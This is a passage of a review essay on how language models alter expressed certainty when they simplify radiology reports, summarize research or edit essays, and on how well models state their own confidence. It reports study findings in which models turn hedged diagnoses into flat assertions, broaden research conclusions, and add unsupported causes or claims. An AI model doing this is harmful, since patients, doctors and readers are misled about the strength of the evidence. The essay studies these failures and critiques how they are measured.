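| gpt-oss-120b | Patient | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

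The models kept 33% to 55% of the diagnoses. Of those, 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became flat assertions. Multiplying the two shares shows that only 11% to 24% of all the original diagnoses reached the reader with their certainty unchanged. Prompts that asked the models to keep hedges raised these figures but left many flat assertions. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was between 82% and 85% for all the plain-prompt rewrites, so anyone relying on it would have had little warning of these changes.

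The handoff prompt asked for a brief summary of the most important information, so losing a diagnosis was not always a fault. A good summary might well omit a condition that the doctors had ruled out. The prompt for patients did not ask for a shorter text, yet all three models kept fewer diagnoses in that version. Some of that difference may come from the search, because the program might not recognize pneumonia if a model rewrote it as "a lung infection".

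Among the diagnoses they kept, the patient versions also preserved the original level of certainty less often than the handoffs did, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues suggest that clinicians expect hedged language, while models writing for patients tend to simplify it. But flat assertions made up 15% to 21% of all the original pairs in the patient versions and 19% to 23% in the handoffs. Patients were therefore less likely than clinicians to see a given doubtful diagnosis with its doubt intact, but no more likely to see it stated flatly.

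### How far to trust the flat-assertion rate

The flat-assertion rate is hard to interpret because 35% of the pairs are negations. Changing "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" would reverse the report, and such errors should be rare. Du and colleagues do not break down the results by level or explain how they determined the level of a diagnosis in the rewritten text. If they searched for the same cues as in the source, they could have counted a faithful sentence such as "the scan did not show pneumonia" as a flat assertion, because "did not show" is not on their list. The list also omits everyday hedges such as "the doctors are not sure whether".

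As a rough calculation, suppose the models kept diagnoses from every level equally often, and 40% of those they kept counted as flat assertions. If none of these flat assertions were negated diagnoses, the models had removed the hedging from about 62% of the hedged diagnoses. If every negated diagnosis counted as a flat assertion, that figure falls to about 7%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is too wide to conclude that two in five hedges disappear.

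The four scores add up to between 84% and 92% of the diagnoses kept, and the paper does not account for the rest.

The finding about the direction of the changes is more reliable. The scoring program counts partial shifts and added hedging only when it finds a cue in the rewrite, so missed wording is less of a problem for them. In every row of the table, partial shifts toward certainty were about two to three times as common as added hedging. Belem and colleagues found the same tendency in most models when the models paraphrased single sentences. The overall rates differ greatly, partly because the two teams count different things.

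### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

A model might fail to preserve a hedge because it cannot identify how much certainty the hedge expresses. To test this, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short snippets, 100 from each certainty level, along with definitions of the levels. For each snippet, the model had to quote the words that signaled the doctor's certainty about a named diagnosis and choose the level. It chose the correct level for 78.4% of the snippets.

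The team also calculated an F1 score for each level. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of the model's "possible" labels that were right, for example) with recall *R* (the share of the true "possible" cases that it found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The model's score was 94.6% for "certain absent" but only 72.2% for "probable" and 67.0% for "possible". It was good at identifying what a doctor had ruled out, but it often mislabeled one degree of doubt as a neighboring one.

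Some of these errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Human reviewers found nearly one pair in five wrong, so even a perfect reader could not have matched every label. The full list of cues also includes "possible" and "could be" at two different levels, and radiologists themselves disagree about where the boundary lies.

The model handled this boundary better when it saw two to five snippets together, with its F1 score rising to 82.7% for "probable" and 76.2% for "possible". Ranking the snippets was harder. The model put two in the right order 86% of the time and all five in the right order 48% of the time, though guessing would get all five right less than 1% of the time.

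Du and colleagues conclude that the model can recognize doubt but gives it too little priority when it writes, and their results support this. If the model had confused "possible" with "probable", it would have changed "possible pneumonia" to "likely pneumonia", and the scoring would have recorded a partial shift toward certainty. Only 4% to 6% of the diagnoses that the models kept shifted this way, so confusion between neighboring levels of certainty cannot explain most of the diagnoses stated as certain, although wording that the scoring missed may explain some.

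Models also answer patients' questions about a report's certainty less reliably than questions about its vocabulary. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, wrote 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 reports and put them to GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model judge rated the answers accurate and complete for 98.1% of questions about terminology but 82.3% of those about diagnostic confidence. The makers of all three models have since released much stronger systems, so the gap may now be smaller.

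### Testing summaries with altered reports

Another study of patient-friendly summaries had more favorable results. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) altered the impressions of CT and MRI reports and checked whether the summaries changed with them. In one example, the original impression described mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with "no evidence of cholecystitis" (inflammation of the gallbladder). The altered version described the thickening as severe and replaced "no evidence" with "cannot exclude". The new summary correctly stated that the thickening was severe and that inflammation "cannot be ruled out".

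This design lets the researchers know exactly what they changed. They swapped up to 16 terms in an impression, using a list of 247 terms with alternatives that a radiologist had checked. In other tests, they removed whole points from an impression. Six models summarized 300 impressions in their original and altered forms, giving 18,000 comparisons.

GPT-5 judged the results. It listed each finding's condition, location, severity and certainty, then separately scored factual faithfulness (whether the unaltered facts survived) and certainty fidelity (whether the summary conveyed the right degree of doubt). The best model, GPT-5-mini, preserved certainty in 85% of summaries after term swaps and in 89% to 90% after removals. Its factual faithfulness scores were 85% to 86% after swaps and 94% to 95% after removals.

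After removals, more of GPT-5-mini's summaries passed the factual test than the certainty test, so a single accuracy score would have hidden some of the failures. But by the researchers' definition, a finding with the wrong certainty should have failed the factual test too. The judge apparently did not apply that definition consistently.

Other models preserved certainty less often than GPT-5-mini, which averaged about 87%. The odds of preserving it were 0.60 times as high for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 80%. For Qwen 3 (4B), a very small open model, the odds were 0.15 times as high, which corresponds to roughly 50%.

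These scores measure only increases in certainty. The judge was instructed to score a summary 0 if it increased certainty and 1 if the certainty was "preserved or matched", with no penalty for weakening a claim. A summary that changed "likely pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" could therefore score 1.

Paschali and colleagues also counted how often a summary failed to reflect a swap, whichever direction the swap went. GPT-5-mini missed 22.3% of swaps of confidence terms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 19.6%. They missed 8.1% and 11.7% of disease-name swaps, respectively. Swaps involving "suspicious", which the team classed as a descriptor, were among those missed most often, with GPT-5-mini missing 24 of 46 and Claude missing 27. A patient would usually learn which disease the radiologist named, but would be less likely to learn how strongly the radiologist suspected it.

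Models also added expressions of doubt and confidence. In a sample of GPT-5-mini's summaries, the team classified 100 additions that had no basis in the report. Of these, 45 were recommendations for follow-up and 12 were qualifiers of confidence.

Poor agreement between raters weakens these results. Two resident radiologists scored 105 of the summaries by the same rules. For certainty fidelity, their agreement was 0.50 on a measure that averages the F1 scores for "preserved" and "increased". Two people who each flagged a few summaries, but never the same ones, would score a little under 0.5. The radiologists therefore hardly agreed on which summaries had inflated the certainty. GPT-5 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.52 and 0.54), which gives little reason to trust its verdict on any one summary. Its averages are more useful for comparing models, and when MedGemma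 was the judge, GPT-5-mini also ranked near the top, just behind MedGemma itself.

The contrast with Du and colleagues' results is striking because a whole summary offers more chances to fail than a single diagnosis, but several differences could explain it. GPT-5 could count doubt expressed in any wording, whereas a fixed list of cues may miss plain-language hedges. The source texts were also much shorter, typically 60 to 140 words compared with an average of 572, and the teams tested different models. Neither team scored its own summaries with the other's method, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

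### What studies of simplified reports have measured

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues had it explain three invented radiology reports in language suitable for a child, 15 times each (*ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, 2023). One report listed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, as a differential diagnosis for a growing mass, using the abbreviation "DD". ChatGPT often presented this as the final diagnosis, and in one version it told the patient that the report had concluded the mass was a glioblastoma. It also added doubt that was not in the reports. One report had found "no evidence" of new cancer in the lymph nodes, but ChatGPT wrote in one version that "they might have cancer".

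Fifteen radiologists each rated one version of every report. In at least three-quarters of the ratings, the radiologist agreed that the version was factually correct, yet the radiologists also marked incorrect passages in 23 of the 45 versions. A version can therefore get a good overall rating for accuracy even if it seriously changes how certain the original report was.

Much of the later research relies on ratings like these. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 studies in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*. The studies included 12,922 simplified reports and 508 evaluators, 387 of whom were patients or other lay people.

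| Outcome | Pooled result | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers' understanding, by their own rating | 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.16 for original reports | 14 (11 for originals) |
| Accuracy, rated by clinicians | 4.45 out of 5 | 27 |
| Completeness, rated by clinicians | 4.53 out of 5 | 14 |
| Suitability for release to patients | 3.93 out of 5 | 3 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 out of 5 | 6 |
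| Reports with any error | 7.2% | 13 |
| Reports with a clinically significant error | 0.9% | 2 |

The review also covered reading level, trust and empathy, but not whether diagnostic certainty was preserved. A clinician who noticed that "possible" was missing might have lowered the accuracy score or recorded an error, but the pooled figures cannot show how often this happened. The 7.2% error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often rewriting changed the certainty of a diagnosis. It is not a safe upper limit either, because the clinicians were not specifically looking for lost hedges.

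Alabed and colleagues add that simplified reports were often longer than the originals, because models insert definitions and explanations. Shortening therefore doesn't always explain why patient versions lose the doubt expressed in the original.

The development of *Rads-Lit*, a tool for simplifying radiology reports, overlooked certainty. Doshi, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, compared 79 prompts, mainly by the school grade that readability formulas assigned to the output. The prompt they chose told the model to "interpret" the finding at a fifth-grade level, and it lowered the average reading grade from 13.7 to 6.2. Radiologists then rated the simplified reports for accuracy, completeness, extra information, urgency and readiness to share, but not for certainty. They agreed that 85% were accurate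 and that 87% conveyed the right urgency.

Readability formulas cannot fill this gap. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, one of those that Doshi and colleagues used, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

"The finding may represent a fracture" has a readability grade of 6.4, and "The finding is a fracture" has a grade of 2.9. A developer who compared only these grades would prefer the second sentence, which removes the doubt. But "The finding may be a fracture" keeps the doubt and has a slightly lower grade, 2.5. A model can therefore use plain language without removing the doubt, but the developer can't tell from the grade whether it has done so.

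Researchers have given even less attention to whether readers understand hedges. Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* and found none that tested whether simplified reports reduce misunderstandings of phrases such as "possible" and "cannot exclude". A reader can rate a report 5 out of 5 for clarity and still misjudge how likely the disease is.

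Models can also make a report too reassuring. In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, two experts checked 2,252 sentences that GPT-4 had written about heart scans. They made only 34 critical annotations, but 21 were for misinterpretations, most of which played down a finding. For example, GPT-4 described a heart wall up to 19 mm thick as "a bit thick". This changes the severity rather than the certainty, but either change could falsely reassure a patient.

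Patient-friendly summaries still have benefits. Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* describes a study in which summaries of lung-screening scans improved comprehension and reduced anxiety, most of all for people with lower English and health literacy. Many patients cannot use the original hedges if they cannot follow the surrounding sentences. In a controlled trial of simplified CT reports for 200 cancer patients, reported by The ASCO Post, researchers also found clinically relevant errors that the model had introduced.

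### Unsupported conclusions after expert review

The usual safeguard is to have a radiologist check the simplified report, but a randomized study from Kiel, Germany, shows that this can fail even under favorable conditions. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) wrote a fictitious brain MRI report about a patient with a meningioma, a usually benign tumor of the membranes around the brain, and had GPT-4o simplify it. Two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, checked that the new version preserved the clinical meaning and neither omitted nor added anything relevant.

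One hundred adults from the radiology waiting area then read either the original or the simplified report, without knowing that AI was involved. The simplified report scored higher than the original for clarity and structure (4.00 vs. 2.17 out of 5) and for tone and trust (4.03 vs. 2.83).

Yet the simplified report contained conclusions that the original did not support. It attributed the patient's headache to the meningioma, although the original had not established the cause. It described the blood supply to the brain as normal because the vessels looked unremarkable, and the thickening of the sinus lining as mild chronic sinus inflammation. GPT-4o inflated certainty here by adding explanations that the radiologist had not offered, which a search for missing hedge words would not have found.

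Horr and colleagues acknowledge these errors and recommend that reviewers check explicitly that a simplified version preserves uncertainty and adds no unsupported causes. Their study covers one report and one simplified version, so it cannot show how often reviewers miss such changes. They also did not test what readers understood.

The questionnaire's item on uncertainty asked how uncertain readers felt after reading, and less uncertainty improved the score for tone and trust. This scoring makes sense if the uncertainty comes from jargon, but a patient whose radiologist is unsure of the diagnosis should feel some uncertainty too. A simplified report could therefore have scored higher because it concealed the radiologist's doubt.

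## Changes of certainty in research summaries and edited essays

A research paper reports what happened to a particular group of people, animals or cells. A summary can overstate that result by sounding more certain than the paper or by applying the result to more cases than the researchers studied. A rewritten radiology report has little room for the second error because it describes one patient.

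### Scope and certainty

The scope of a claim is the range of cases it covers. Take an invented sentence from a drug trial: "The drug may have lowered blood pressure in the men we studied." A model could overstate it in either of these ways:

- Wider scope: "The drug may lower blood pressure."
- Higher certainty: "The drug lowered blood pressure in the men we studied."

The wider version keeps "may" but also covers women and future patients, so it could mislead a doctor about whether the result applies to a female patient. The more certain version still covers only the men in the trial, but it misleads the doctor about how strong the evidence was.

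A summary can also overstate the evidence by widening a claim while keeping the same hedge. A claim about everyone cannot be more probable than the same claim about some of them, so the wider claim usually needs a stronger hedge.

A rewrite can broaden a claim while making it sound less certain. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from human writers. A paper reported that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting among adolescents. The public version was about parents and kids in general and suggested that such talk "could" cause eating disorders. It was broader and made a causal claim, but it sounded less certain than the paper.

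Readers partly separate how broadly a conclusion applies from how credible it is. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) collected five-point ratings of research conclusions from 432 people and 100 chatbot sessions. Some conclusions were generics, which are present-tense statements about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Putting a conclusion in the past tense made it seem narrower (by 0.36 points) but slightly more credible (by 0.05). Adding "might" or "the study suggests" also made it seem narrower (by 0.30), but less credible (by 0.14). Laypeople took generics to apply more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a scientist who writes one may convey a wider claim than intended.

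### Summaries of research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models widen the scope of a study's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of journal abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two researchers checked each text for three signs of a broad conclusion: a generic statement, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, agreed closely with them on a sample of 100 (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

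Some of the counted changes were slight. DeepSeek, for example, changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a statement linking bariatric surgery to less cancer. Others could affect treatment. One abstract said that two specific doses of dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

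The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical journal abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 (70B) | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 (70B) | 89 | 76 | 93 |
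| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Given a plain request, LLaMA 3.3 widened the conclusions in 71 of the 80 abstracts that had only limited ones. It narrowed the conclusions in two of the other 20, and none of the six newer models did so in more than five.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models produced significantly broader conclusions than the originals, and that the Claude models did not. But a single summary separates some models in the two groups. ChatGPT-4.5, which is among the six, produced 41 broad summaries, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not, produced 40. Under the stricter threshold that the researchers set to allow for multiple comparisons (0.025), neither model differs significantly from the abstracts. Companies have since replaced all ten models, so the figures are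 more useful as evidence that the problem exists than as a guide to choosing a model.

The results also provide little evidence about science outside medicine. Only the four older models summarized the other 100 abstracts, which came from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Of those abstracts, 88 already had a broad conclusion, so summaries could broaden only 12. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the totals leaves between 83 and 91 broad summaries per model, so the models hardly changed the overall count.

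When the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled overall, although they fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of something more when they try not to, but they have not tested that explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction did not mention scope, and a broad claim such as "bariatric surgery is associated with less cancer" does not look inaccurate. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording, so other requests for accuracy might work better.

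Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that their least random setting distorted certainty more, mostly by inflating it. The two teams used different models and tasks, but a fix for broadened conclusions may not also preserve hedges.

Human experts were less likely than the models to draw broad conclusions when summarizing the 100 full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates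 the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 68% for the models. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closer to the abstracts, and the experts were writing for other experts, so they had less reason to hype a result than a university press office does.

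ChatGPT-5 also favored broad wording when offered a choice. Peters and colleagues asked people and language models how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. 64% of people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified sentence in 52% of its responses, whereas DeepSeek mostly chose the same wording as people.

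### Doubt lost before the summary, and doubt inside it

Even a summary that matches an abstract perfectly may express more certainty than the full paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals. But models often have access only to the abstract, and then they cannot recover caveats that appear later in the paper.

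*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, while assertive wording stayed stable. This would fit with models deleting hedges without adding words like "clearly", but the field's writing habits could have changed for other reasons.

*Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) was an early attempt to trace uncertainty from a source into its summary. GPT-4 summarized 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, then marked the expressions of uncertainty in the articles and the summaries and sorted them into five types, including possibility ("it may be raining"), belief ("he believes") and condition ("if it rains"). A program matched each marked passage in a summary to the most similar section of the article and checked whether the same type of uncertainty appeared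 there.

Of the 632 expressions in the summaries, 426 had a match, and the matching sections of the articles contained 865. This gives

precision = 426/632 ≈ 0.67 and recall = 426/865 ≈ 0.49.

About a third of the doubt in the summaries therefore had no counterpart of the same type in the matching section. GPT-4 may have added or altered some of it. Mistakes in the marking could also explain part of the gap, since linguists who checked two further articles judged the marking to be about 80% accurate. One "may" in a summary can stand for several in the source, so the recall figure does not mean that half the doubt disappeared.

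The summaries hedged more often than the articles, with about 2.7 marked expressions per 100 words compared with about 1.5. A summary could therefore look suitably cautious even if it hedged different claims than the article did.

### How often people exaggerate

Scientists, press officers and journalists exaggerated findings long before language models existed. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities, and 668 news stories based on them, with the original papers. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with later material.

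| Stronger than in the paper | Press releases, 2011 | News, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–2015 | News, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 36% | 51% | 55% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 39% | 27% | 49% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or other non-human studies | 36% | 47% | 21% | 33% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases. In the 2011 material, 81% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. The later study found almost the same gap for causal claims but no such link for advice. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of exaggerated advice is questionable, because it would count a journalist's sensible warning against eating too much chocolate as exaggeration.

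These rates combine changes in scope, certainty and causality. Applying a result from mice to people widens its scope. On the scale for causal claims, changing "might increase cancer risk" to "increases cancer risk" raises certainty. Changing "is associated with" to "might increase" adds both a causal claim and a hedge. Bratton and colleagues cite later research in which readers did not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase". Ignoring changes among those three phrases lowers the exaggeration rates.

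People may also improve when someone points out the problem. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found overstated causal claims in 28% of relevant press releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after the first study attracted wide publicity. The researchers caution that other factors or chance could explain the drop.

Wührl and colleagues asked people with degrees in relevant subjects to judge certainty and scope separately in 800 pairs, each made up of a finding from a paper and a report of it in the news or on Twitter. Certainty differed in 60% of pairs and rose in about 33%, so it fell in about 27%. Changes in scope were more one-sided. News reports were broader than the paper in 42.5% of cases and narrower in 28.5%, and tweets were broader in 67.4% and narrower in 16.5%. The raters agreed poorly on both properties (kappa about 0.20), so some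 of the changes probably reflect differences between raters. Peters and Chin-Yee got much better agreement on scope by looking for grammatical signs instead of asking for an overall impression.

The rate at which human writers appear to change certainty depends heavily on the method used to measure it. Belem and colleagues, using a model as the judge, found changed certainty in only 23.9% of news texts from the same collection, rather than 60%. It is therefore unsafe to compare a model's rate from one study with a human rate from another. Where researchers applied one method to both, the models they tested did worse than the human writers. With the same judge, 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions changed certainty, and the models' article summaries were broader than those in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Neither comparison was fully controlled, since the journalists had their own editorial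 goals and may have known more than the single sentence given to the models.

### Essays that became more neutral

Research summaries mostly overstate certainty, but the evidence from essays is less clear. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini and 45 to write without a model. Of those with access, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and the other 27 relied heavily on the model. Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

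The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, which would raise a share of 30% to about 51%. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs.

The trial did not randomly assign people to use the model heavily. Those who chose to may already have had weaker opinions about money, and the trial has no earlier drafts showing what they would have written alone. A neutral essay can also express certainty, since a writer can be completely sure that money helps only up to a point. Still, if a user had a firm view, a neutral essay would hide it.

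In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the essays, then compared the results with the students' own revisions. To measure how far each revision shifted an essay's meaning, they converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The models shifted the essays further than the students did, and in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

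Such numbers also reflect style, so a large shift does not prove that a claim changed. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of them about its content. In one printed example, though, the claim clearly changed. A student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku made the conclusion firmer by deleting "perhaps". It also reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

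Other edits strengthened the argument. One student had acknowledged that both sides made valid points before favoring self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini instead wrote that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits are greater, though nobody had carried out an assessment. Huber and Niklaus (2025) similarly found in *CLEAR* that models asked to improve arguments made them shorter and more persuasive.

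The evidence suggests that when most models restate someone else's finding, they raise its certainty more often than they lower it. Two of the five models in Belem and colleagues' main experiment, however, raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often. When models help to write an opinion, they may instead make the writer sound less committed. Adding a hedge to every sentence would restore the student's "perhaps", but it would make an essay that already leaves the question about money unanswered more evasive.

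## How models state confidence and why they change the writer's

A model rewriting a report has to convey the writer's confidence, rather than its own as in question answering. Researchers have studied question answering for longer and have good ways to score it. A model has good verbal calibration if the confidence it states in its text, as a number ("80% sure") or in words ("probably"), matches how often it is right. A model can have this skill and still handle other people's hedges poorly.

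### Asking a model how sure it is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that these probabilities apply to the wording rather than the claim, so they don't directly measure confidence in the claim. For example, a model might give "pneumonia", "a lung infection" and "an infected lung" a probability of 30% each, so that no single answer looks likely even though all three mean much the same thing.

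The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, which also works when its maker keeps the token probabilities private. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions with four options. It asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and told the models that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess.

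They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score rewards honesty, because a model whose true chance of being right is *q* can expect a score of

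(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875.

The Brier score also reveals a weakness that expected calibration error (ECE) misses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has an ECE of zero if it always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, even though that confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. If the model is right 76% of the time, its Brier score is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, which is much worse than the best models' scores.

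Models also hedge without being asked. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats token probabilities, stated confidence and spontaneous hedging as separate signals, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

### From overconfident chatbots to current models

*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, on trivia questions. The chatbot answered 29% of them confidently, but only 14% of those answers were correct. The team found that a separate program could predict from the chatbot's internal activity how likely an answer was to be right. They used these predictions to control a second version of the chatbot, which reworded each answer to sound as sure or unsure as the prediction warranted, for example by starting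 with "I'm not sure, but my guess is".

Lin and colleagues instead trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its own confidence. They measured how often it solved each type of arithmetic problem, then trained it on about 10,000 examples that gave this success rate as the correct confidence. The examples expressed the rate as a percentage or as one of five words, such as "medium", which they scored as 50%. Using one rate for a whole type of problem can mislabel the easy ones. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might be labeled with low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

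After GPT-3 was trained on addition and subtraction, its stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220 on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, compared with 0.374 for its token probabilities. But on multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, worse than the token probabilities (0.104) and no better than stating the same number every time (0.153).

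Later chat models could give a useful numerical confidence estimate without special training. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that asking such models directly could work better than using their token probabilities. Broader evaluations then found that the models were systematically overconfident, that prompt wording mattered a great deal, and that no way of asking was always best.

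By 2026 the best models had improved a lot, but models still differed widely. The table shows some of ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results. The last column is the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Correct answers | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
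| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, but partly because they answered more questions correctly. The volunteer's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since it halved the score (lower is better) that the same confidence on every answer would have given. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, would have done better with a confidence of 55% on every answer. Most of its answers had a confidence either near 25% or above 80%.

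This test used one volunteer and 200 deliberately awkward questions. A quarter of them could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Somewhat older models gave similar results on more typical questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This is probably because their stated confidence changes too little with difficulty.

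To vary the difficulty precisely, the team gave each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across all four ranges, the models marketed as reasoning models stated an average of 53.5%, close to the true 54.2%, while the others stated 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%. Companies have since released stronger models, so these results are probably out of date, although Flash-Lite shows that newer models are not always better calibrated.

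### How models read other people's hedges

To preserve a hedge, a model has to estimate how strong it is. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this ability with 14 phrases, from "almost certain" to "very unlikely". They put each phrase in statements that readers could not check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked 94 people and ten models what probability the speaker had in mind. Answers were given in steps of five percentage points.

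The team scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same one. For example, if 30% of people took "likely" to mean 70%, a model that gave the same answer would score 30. Always choosing the most popular answer would give an average of 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, Google's Gemini 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. Two very small ones, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), did much worse and did not put the phrases in a sensible order.

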